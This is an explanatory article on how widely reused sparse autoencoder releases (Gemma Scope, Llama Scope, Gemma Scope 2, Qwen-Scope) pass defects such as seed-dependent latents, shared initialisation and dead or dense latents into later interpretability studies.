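# Inherited flaws of widely shared sparse autoencoder releases

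## How released sparse autoencoders work and why they are reused

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector from inside a language model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, use SAEs to look for the concepts that a language model represents, such as a language, a topic or a writing style. Ideally, each learned direction stands for one concept. Good SAEs for a modern model are expensive to train, so many researchers download sets that a few laboratories have trained and released. Every study that uses a released SAE inherits its defects, and the people who run the study may not notice them. Studies that share an SAE may therefore go wrong in the same way.

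The full set of directions in one trained SAE is its dictionary, and each released file holds one dictionary. A suite is a collection of SAEs released together for one model family. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE. Many papers call these units "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) keeps that word for the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent. The distinction is useful here because several of the flaws are mismatches between latents and features. An inherited flaw is a defect of a released dictionary that enters a later study and that more data or more care within that study's design does not remove.

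### Activations and superposition

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. A vector called the residual stream runs through all the layers and has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token on its own. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. An SAE can work on the residual stream or on the output of either block.

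Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the hypothesis that an activation is a combination of independent features, each of which is a direction, with the length along that direction giving the feature's strength. Under this hypothesis, only a few features are active at once, and there are more features than the vector has dimensions. If this is right, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and they cannot even all be perpendicular, since a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions.

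A space can hold many more directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. He and colleagues placed about 131,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with only a little interference as long as few features are active together. An SAE can succeed only as far as the hypothesis holds, and He and colleagues acknowledge known exceptions, including features that do not fit on a single line.

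### What the network computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x with n entries and computes a strength for each of M latents, where M, the width of the dictionary, is much larger than n. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, f is the list of M strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The columns of D are the latents' directions. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry is not zero. Three versions of σ are in use:

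- ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and turns the rest into zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent, and otherwise turns it into zero.

Training adjusts the weights, over billions of tokens in the larger projects, to make a loss as small as possible. For Gemma Scope the loss is

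L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the latents that fire, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalised. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train with an approximate one. Early ReLU SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of their number. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that this makes latents sparse but also shrinks their strengths. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, since K already limits the count. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target number of active latents, so the trainers can aim for a sparsity level directly.

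None of these losses rewards a latent for matching a concept. Trainers hope that optimizing for accurate, sparse reconstruction will also produce latents that match concepts, and often it seems to. But a dictionary can reconstruct accurately and sparsely with latents that don't match concepts, and many of the problems with dictionaries arise this way.

A toy example shows how ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU can treat the same activation differently. Activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three latents, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The example omits the constants, and the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction. The activation (3, 5) then gives raw strengths of 3 for A, 5 for B and 5.8 for C. Plain ReLU keeps all three and reconstructs (6.48, 9.64), which is far too large, though a real ReLU SAE learns encoder weights that avoid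 this. TopK with K = 1 keeps only C and reconstructs (3.48, 4.64), a squared error of 0.36. JumpReLU with thresholds of 2 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C keeps A and B and reconstructs the activation exactly.

The loss is 0.36 + λ with C alone and 2λ with A and B, so A and B give the lower loss when λ is below 0.36, and C does when λ is above it. If A, B and C had labels, a researcher who read them would report two concepts in the first case and a single different concept in the second. The language model and its activation would be the same in both cases, and the reports would differ because of the value of λ that the SAE's trainers chose.

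### How researchers measure a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. L0 does not measure accuracy, for which there are two common measures.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean. In the toy case with K = 1, suppose a second token has the activation (5, 1). Latent A has the largest strength, so the reconstruction is (5, 0) and the squared error is 1. Adding the first token's error of 0.36 gives a total of 1.36. The mean of the two activations is (4, 3), and predicting it for both tokens gives a squared error of 5 + 5 = 10. The FVU is therefore 0.136, at an L0 of 1.

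The Llama Scope paper (He et al.) reports "explained variance", but its printed formula divides the error by the squared length of the activation, whereas FVU divides it by the squared distance from the mean. On the two toy tokens, the Llama Scope formula gives about 0.98, while one minus the FVU is 0.86. The Llama Scope formula gives better scores when activations have a large mean, so its numbers can't be compared directly with Gemma Scope's. Comparing the releases requires a separate evaluation that uses one measure for all of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports FVU on the same Wikipedia text for 44 released dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and an OpenAI release for the small model GPT-2.

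Delta LM loss measures damage to the language model rather than distance between vectors. The experimenter runs the model, replaces the true activation at one site with the SAE's reconstruction, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. When He and colleagues did this at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with their wider dictionary, the loss rose by 0.162. If they measured loss in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose by about 18 percent.

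SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta LM loss. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites of Gemma 2 but consistently higher delta LM loss on the residual stream. They guess that this is because the stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, so a small error there harms everything downstream, whereas the output of one attention or MLP block is a small part of the total. They took both measures on text from the same distribution as the training text, excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document, so users with other text need to measure again.

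Neither number tests whether a latent matches a concept. Researchers often test this with a classifier trained on labeled examples, the simplest being a linear probe. To build one for French, a researcher records the activations on French and non-French texts, then fits weights w and a constant a so that w·x + a is positive for French and negative otherwise. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, a single direction in the activations is enough to distinguish French, regardless of what the SAE does with that information. A k-sparse probe is the same classifier restricted to k inputs, usually k latents of an SAE. With k = 1, it tests whether one latent can detect French well by itself, and raising k shows how many latents the dictionary has spread the concept across. If a probe on the raw activations does much better than a k-sparse probe on the latents, the dictionary may represent the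 concept poorly. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that both probes get the same labels and tuning, since the comparison is unfair otherwise.

### The public suites

Three suites recur in the literature on inherited flaws, and a fourth large one appeared in 2026. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, covers the open Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and more than 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Llama Scope, from a group led from Fudan University, covers a single model with what its makers count as 256 SAEs. A quarter of these are strictly transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. Gemma Scope 2 extends Google DeepMind's work to Gemma 3, including the versions tuned to follow instructions in a chat. The fourth suite, Qwen-Scope, covers the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-Scope*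 (Qwen Team, 2026) lists 14 groups of SAEs over seven models, which comes to 544 dictionaries if each layer is counted separately.

| Suite | Language models | Sites | Widths | Sparsity | Training text and tokens | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B and chat-tuned 9B, three layers each | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16K and 65K (2B) or 16K and 131K (9B) at all layers; up to 1M at a few | Several L0 levels per site | Gemma 1 pretraining mix; 4, 8 or 16 billion, depending on width | 31 July 2024 |
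| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B base, all layers | The same three, plus transcoders | 32K, 128K | K = 50 | SlimPajama, a public web corpus; tokens not stated | October 2024 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat-tuned, all layers | The same three, plus transcoders and multi-layer variants | 16K and 262K at all layers; up to 1M at four | Target L0 of 10 or 100 at all layers; 10, 50 or 150 at four | Gemma 3 pretraining mix, with chat data for tuned models; tokens not stated | 19 December 2025 |
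| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, all layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | K = 50 or 100 | In-house pretraining data; tokens not stated | May 2026 (paper) |

The suites are less complete than their totals suggest. A user who needs every layer of a Gemma 3 model can choose from four SAEs per site, with two widths at two sparsity levels each. More options are available at only four layers, as are the few copies trained from different random seeds. For its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, Qwen-Scope offers a narrow dictionary with K = 50 and a wide one with K = 100, so a user who sees a difference between them cannot tell whether width or sparsity caused it. Google DeepMind also switched to nested ("Matryoshka") training between its two suites, so a result from the older suite may not hold for the newer one.

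The most obvious reason to reuse released SAEs is that training them takes a lot of computation and storage, whereas training a linear probe takes almost none. Gemma Scope took more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations need this much storage because they are far larger than the tokens they represent. According to He and colleagues, a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8,000, and each SAE they train at the same site would need that activation again. Google DeepMind's sequel, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the original, and over a trillion trained parameters in total.

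These figures are for whole suites, and a single dictionary needs far fewer resources. He and colleagues generated activations as they went instead of storing them, and report that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, is then enough to train SAEs on a model of 8 billion parameters. Most groups lack the resources to train hundreds of dictionaries covering all layers, which are needed to follow a computation through the network. Researchers studying only one layer could often train their own SAE. When they use a released one instead, they do so partly for convenience and partly because other people use the same file. He and colleagues say they want to reduce redundant training and give researchers a "common language". Sharing a file does have this benefit, because two groups who discuss its latent 6159 are talking about the same thing, which they would not be if each had trained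 its own SAE.

### From a release to a paper

The files are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. A researcher usually loads them with SAELens, an open-source library, in a few lines of code that name a release and one dictionary within it. Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, recommends widths of 64K or 256K and a medium L0 for most purposes, although its sample code loads a 16K dictionary with low L0. The team's post to other researchers, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, suggests the 262K dictionaries at medium L0. Releases also differ in how activations must be prepared. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights work on raw activations because their makers folded the scaling into the weights after training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to centre and normalise each activation before using OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries.

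Next the researcher has to find latents relevant to the question, and the Qwen Team describe the two usual ways. The first is to run the SAE on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, average each latent's strength within each set, and take the latents with the largest difference. The second is to search written descriptions of the latents, which the public website Neuronpedia hosts for many releases. On a release page such as Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope*, a visitor can search these descriptions, jump to a latent by its number, and browse the latents of each layer.

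A language model writes most such descriptions, since no team could label millions of latents by hand. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a latent fired most strongly and had it describe the common pattern and grade how consistent it was. McDougall and colleagues showed a model some passages where the latent fires and some where it does not, asked for an explanation, and then tested whether the model could use that explanation to sort further passages. He and colleagues used only the passages where a latent fires most strongly, as they note, so a label can be right about those and wrong about the rest. A study that reuses both the weights and the labels therefore relies on the earlier labeling as well as the earlier training.

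The researcher can then count where the latents fire, feed them to a classifier, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. The Qwen Team used steering on a Qwen3 model that had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They ranked the latents by strength, found a Chinese-language latent, number 6159, near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. Every part of such a result, from the choice of latent to the size of the effect, depends on one sparse autoencoder file.

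Nobody seems to have counted how much of the literature relies on released SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues survey 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, which gives some idea of the field's size, but they sort the studies by design, use and task, not by whose dictionaries they used. The public register that accompanies the survey could be a starting point for such a count. Popularity figures are a poor substitute. The main repository, Google's *gemma-scope*, had 162 likes on Hugging Face about nine months after its first files were uploaded, but likes don't measure how many studies used it.

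Individual papers show this reuse. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven language models, using Gemma Scope 2 for three, Llama Scope for one, and other existing releases for the rest. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the same two suites because it aimed to audit the tools "practitioners actually use". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats its main tests on two Gemma Scope dictionaries and also takes the labels from Neuronpedia. These papers are not a representative sample, so they don't show what share of all SAE work depends on the big suites. Newcomers also encounter the same files early. ARENA, a training course for people who want to do AI safety research, taught with the 2024 Gemma Scope dictionaries, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the new suite will replace them in the course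 material.

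## Flaws of the file, the recipe and the method

Suppose a researcher searches a released dictionary for a latent that fires on court citations and finds none. This result reflects an inherited flaw only if the dictionary has a gap. The researcher may instead have searched badly or loaded the file wrongly, or the language model may not represent court citations as a separate concept.

A flaw counts as inherited if it was in the released weights before the study began, it changes what the study reports, and the researchers could not have removed it by collecting more text or checking their work while using the same weights. A mistake made within one study fails the last condition. For example, if researchers pick a "legal" latent by comparing French contracts with English novels, the latent may respond to French rather than to legal text, but they can fix this by choosing better texts, without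 replacing the weights.

Some apparent flaws in an SAE are oddities of the language model itself. If the model uses one direction for two concepts, an accurate dictionary should have one latent for both. A linear probe on the raw activations would also confuse the two concepts, which shows that the SAE did not introduce the problem.

Loading errors are harder to recognise because they can look like a gap in the dictionary. Gemma Scope's weights work on raw activations, so a user who scales the activations first gives the encoder inputs of the wrong size. In the toy JumpReLU dictionary of the previous section, halving the activation (3, 5) gives (1.5, 2.5), which puts latent A below its threshold of 2, so it no longer fires even though nothing is wrong with it. Comparing L0 and FVU on ordinary text with the published values should catch most of these errors.

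### The swap test

Once a researcher has excluded these other causes, they can classify the flaw by what has to change for it to disappear. A file flaw disappears when someone reruns the same recipe with a new random seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. A recipe flaw persists across seeds but disappears when the trainers change the width, the sparsity, the loss or the training text. A method flaw persists through all of these changes. Since all SAEs have it, the researcher can detect it only by comparing them with something else, such as a linear probe. The main candidate for a method flaw is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate in some cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there. The researchers who named it found it in every SAE they tested.

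The test can't prove that a flaw belongs to the method, because nobody can try every width, loss and training text. "Method flaw" therefore always means that the flaw has survived the changes people have tried so far. A change of recipe also usually changes the random starting weights, since a dictionary with twice as many latents can't start from the same ones. If a flaw disappears after one such change, it may have been a file flaw. To call it a recipe flaw, a researcher needs several dictionaries trained with the old recipe from different seeds, all of which have the flaw.

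### How much depends on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAEs differ when only the random seed changes. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one file need not correspond to latent 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the latents passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block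 of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, bringing the total to nine. On average, about 35 percent of the latents in each SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the results significantly better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One latent in the first SAE fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent fires. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who had downloaded only the second file might not have found the citation latent.

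Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. On average, a latent in one SAE had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the others. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

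The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that narrower dictionaries agree more. Two later papers fit that pattern. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares three widths, though its widest dictionaries also have twice the K of the others. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) repeats Paulo and Belrose's procedure on a dictionary of only 15 latents, using a single pairing.

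| Source | Dictionary | Rule for a match | Share found again in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 latents | Direction only | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Decoder only | About 75% |
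| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 latents | Direction only | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 latents | Direction only | 91.8% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B, 15 latents | Direction only | 93.3% |

Llama Scope's wider dictionaries have about 131,000 latents and were trained with TopK on a model closely related to Llama 3 8B, so the 30 percent figure is the nearest available guide to them. Testing whether it applies would require training another dictionary with a different seed, because the release has only one file for each layer, site and width.

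*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) disputes the pessimistic reading, arguing that high consistency is attainable and reporting a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is the average cosine similarity after pairing, not the share of latents that match. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.80, or that half have a perfect partner and the other half have one at 0.60, below the usual threshold. The average implies only that more than a third of the latents exceed 0.7.

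In theory, separately trained SAEs could learn the same dictionary. If a dictionary reconstructs the data exactly with K latents per token, no two combinations of K latents give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations, then only that dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its latents. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, TopK SAEs recovered them with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for ordinary ReLU SAEs. But the SAEs in that test had the correct width and K, which are unknown for a language model, and real SAEs do not reconstruct exactly. On real models, the ranking was reversed. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 81 percent of latents stable in a ReLU dictionary with an L0 of 62, against 52 percent for TopK with K = 64. However, the ReLU dictionary explained 83 percent of the variance,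 against 89 percent for TopK.

JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, fell between the two, with about 62 percent stable and 3 percent unstable at an L0 of 58. Raising K made TopK dictionaries less stable in both studies. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but in the GPT-2 experiment that share levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differ, just as two square grids laid at different angles can cover the same floor. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows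 that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but they don't claim that it produces all of them.

If they are right, an unstable latent is one of several equally good ways to divide up a region, rather than noise. Most of the unstable latents in GPT-2 fired rarely and responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. This is reassuring for someone who uses the whole reconstruction, but less so for someone whose result depends on one latent chosen for its apparent meaning.

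A researcher can't compute a latent's stability across seeds from a single released file, but the latent's description may give a hint. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88 percent accuracy from their descriptions alone. A high description score is not enough to show that a latent is stable, since SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced latents with high-scoring descriptions, and few of those latents reappeared across seeds.

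### Matching directions are not matching latents

Most of these comparisons are between directions, but a latent's behaviour can change while its direction stays the same. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries allow two encoders that reconstruct equally well but fire different latents on the same activations. As a rough example, the toy dictionary could encode the activation (3, 5) as A and B together or, less accurately, as C alone. The results of a study that counts where a latent fires could therefore change with the seed even if every direction stayed the same.

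Latents that match across seeds can also differ in their effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether vision-model latents that match by direction across seeds also match in their effect on the output. Of 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent passed. Almost no pairs passed in the control comparisons, so a match in direction is some evidence of a match in effect, but in two of the three settings most matched latents were not interchangeable. It is not known whether language models give similar figures. If they do, the shares in the table above overstate how often a second seed would reproduce a steering result.

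Several groups have proposed training recipes that produce dictionaries that agree better across seeds, though these recipes don't repair files people have already downloaded. Nelson and colleagues report that their variant improves both stability and reconstruction over standard TopK. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports closer agreement between seeds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one, though some of its latents became less reproducible during that final training.

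### Released files that share an origin

A researcher who can't retrain a dictionary may look for the same latent in another released file. This is a good check only if the second file could easily have lacked that latent, and many released files are too closely related for that.

Every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, according to a personal communication from Google DeepMind's team that Paulo and Belrose report. Two dictionaries of the same shape therefore presumably began with identical weights. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched Gemma Scope latents across layers and found that similarity remained significant for about five layers. Paulo and Belrose think these positive results probably depend on the shared seed. The seed may also affect a simpler check, which is to see whether a latent appears in two Gemma Scope files with the same site and width but different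 L0. The latent may appear in both because they started with the same weights.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat-tuned models by taking the finished SAEs for the base models and continuing to train them on chat data. This makes it easy to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, which was one of their aims. But if the same flaw appears in both SAE files, the chat file may have inherited it from the base file.

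The multi-layer models in the suite also began as single-layer SAEs. McDougall and colleagues went through the layers in order, taking latents from each SAE and skipping any that closely resembled ones they had already taken. In the multi-layer model they tracked, the decoder directions drifted during training but stayed fairly close to their starting values. They take this to suggest that the single-layer latents were already good approximations of suitable multi-layer latents. Training may instead have settled on the good solution nearest its starting point. Training a multi-layer model from random weights would help decide between these explanations.

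The two Gemma suites also share a recipe. McDougall and colleagues say that they "largely kept" the first suite's training method, and the learning rate, batch size and initialization scheme are the same. The newer suite is still a partial test for recipe flaws because it uses a new sparsity penalty and nested training. Llama Scope, from a different group, initializes its SAEs in nearly the same way, with random decoder directions, an encoder that copies them and biases of zero. But its language model, training text and loss all differ from Gemma Scope's, so agreement between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope is much stronger evidence than agreement within either suite.

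Gemma Scope 2 includes some files made for the seed swap. For the variants that have extra seeds, McDougall and colleagues released them for exactly one combination of width and L0, out of twelve for residual-stream SAEs at the four specially covered layers. Users of any other combination have to train their own copies or assume that what holds for the released one also holds for theirs.

### A latent that only one dictionary has

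Often a latent is missing from one dictionary but present in another, and this is the hardest case to assign to the file, the recipe or the method. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. found a latent in their 128K dictionary that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in their 32K dictionary covers historical movements in general. They conclude that wider dictionaries learn new features.

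If the 32K dictionary lacks a Brexit latent because of its width, the gap is a recipe flaw, but one file of each width can't establish this. If every run had an even chance of learning the latent, whatever its width, the narrow dictionary would lack it and the wide one would have it in a quarter of such pairs. With five seeds at each width, the chance of finding the latent in all the wide dictionaries and none of the narrow ones would be about one in a thousand, so that result would be evidence that width matters. If some of the narrow dictionaries had the latent, the gap would be at least partly a file flaw.

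*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes the same comparison on a larger scale, using Gemma Scope. It takes latents from a dictionary of 32,768 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and adds them one at a time to a dictionary of 16,384. Latents with cosine similarity below 0.4 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, whereas more similar ones made it worse. The dissimilar latents therefore carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks.

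A latent missing from the smaller dictionary may be missing for reasons other than the dictionary's size. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and the 32K ones on 8 billion, and the two files also had different starting weights. The comparison lacks a control, which would be a second 16K dictionary trained with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents appear in only one training run, so some of the second dictionary's latents would probably improve the first dictionary too.

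If no SAE of any width has a Brexit latent, a linear probe on the raw activations can help identify the cause. If the probe detects Brexit, the gap looks like a method flaw. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent Brexit along a single direction at that layer, in which case the SAEs are not at fault. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use.

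A gap may have causes at more than one level. Suppose a Brexit latent appears in 40 percent of narrow runs and 95 percent of wide ones. The recipe then determines how likely a run is to find the latent, and the seed determines which files lack it. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 38 percent of latents were neither stable nor unstable by Gerasimov and colleagues' definitions, so such cases are probably not rare. A single retraining is weak evidence about a latent like that, and the useful figure is the share of runs that find it.

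## Dead latents and constantly active latents

A researcher who finds no latent for Brexit has usually searched only the latents that fired on some sample of text. Some of the remaining latents are dead, meaning they never fire on anything, while others fire too rarely to show up in the sample. A few latents fire on so many tokens that it is hard to say what they represent.

### When a latent counts as dead

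A dead latent is one that never fires on a stated sample of text. The sample must be stated because a latent that doesn't fire on one sample may fire on a larger or different one. He and colleagues call a latent inactive if it does not fire once in 100,000 tokens, and they consider a share of about 10 percent satisfactory. In their narrower dictionaries, that would be about 3,300 of the 32,768 latents. They say this share includes very rare features and possible training failures, and may be higher in wider dictionaries.

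If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens and its firings are independent, the chance that it never fires in N tokens is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens on average has a 37 percent chance of looking dead in the Llama Scope window. The table gives the chance of looking dead for rarer latents and larger samples. The firing-frequency histograms for Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 use the two largest samples.

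| Average firing rate | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 20.5 million | 51.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 99% | 81% | 60% |

In practice, a latent's firings come in bursts, which makes it more likely to not fire at all in a sample and so appear dead. A Brexit latent may fire ten times in one article and then not again for a million tokens. Its average rate is still about one in 100,000, but it has about a 90 percent chance of appearing dead in 100,000 tokens.

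The same token window will also tend to label more latents dead in a wider dictionary with the same L0, even if its training went equally well, because its average latent fires less often. The average firing rate is L0 divided by width, so with K = 50 an average latent fires about 153 times per 100,000 tokens in the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries and 38 times in the wider ones.

A latent can also be inactive because the sample lacks the kind of text that activates it. In the toy TopK dictionary with K = 1, latent B fires on neither (3, 5) nor (5, 1), because C is stronger on the first and A on the second. B is dead on that sample, but it would fire on (0, 5). A latent for court citations may likewise be inactive on 100,000 tokens of web text but fire often on court opinions. A longer sample of the same kind helps distinguish rare latents from dead ones, and text from the suspected domain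 helps find latents that the first sample could not have activated.

### Why latents die in training

Training adjusts a latent's encoder weights and direction only on tokens where the latent fires. On any other token its strength is zero, so changing its direction slightly would not change the reconstruction, and the gradient is zero. Training the toy dictionary on only (3, 5) and (5, 1) would change A and C but not B. JumpReLU is a partial exception, because its approximate gradient can still move a latent's threshold when the latent's raw strength is near it.

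One remedy is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights partway through training. Another, called "ghost grads", gives dead latents an artificial gradient. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported in early 2024 that a bug had applied ghost grads to every latent at the start of training and had improved the training loss. The method's benefit therefore can't have come only from reviving dead latents.

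A third remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) measured its effect on SAEs for medical document search, which work on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) rather than on activations inside a language model. With 9,216 latents and K = 64, 29.4 percent of latents never fired on the training corpus or queries. Adding the auxiliary loss cut this share to 0.4 percent, while raising K to 256 without the loss cut it to 4.1 percent. The number of dead latents varied little across three seeds, so by the swap test this looks like a recipe flaw, though which latents die may still depend on the seed.

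He and colleagues used no auxiliary loss, since dead latents were rarely a problem for them. But they had noticed that with a fixed K some latents did not fire until halfway through training, so they started with K at 4,096 and lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. At the start, one latent in eight fires on each token in the narrower dictionaries, so far more latents receive gradients. For the Gemma suites, Lieberum and colleagues similarly raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 training steps, and McDougall and colleagues over the first 50,000.

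These remedies can fail in very sparse dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, especially with nested training. This happened even though the SAEs had an auxiliary loss. The latents still fired occasionally, but far less than once per window used to detect dead ones. Gemma Scope 2 combines nested training with L0 targets as low as 10, so its sparsest files may have the same problem, although they use a different activation function.

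There seem to be no published dead-latent rates for the individual Gemma Scope or Llama Scope files. Both release papers show firing-frequency histograms for a few dictionaries, and the 10 percent figure for Llama Scope is a training guideline, not a measurement of each file. Users who need the rate have to measure it themselves and should state the sample they used.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

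Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues compared firing frequencies across SAE widths from 16K to 524K at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Most latents fired less often in wider SAEs, but a cluster of very frequent ones remained. Earlier work had found such clusters in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

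He et al. aimed to keep dense latents below 2 percent of the total, but at K = 50 their dictionaries meet this target automatically. Each dense latent adds more than 0.1 to L0, so a dictionary with an L0 of 50 must have fewer than 500 of them. Five hundred latents make up 1.5 percent of the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries and 0.4 percent of the wider ones. Meeting the target is therefore not evidence that Llama Scope has unusually few dense latents.

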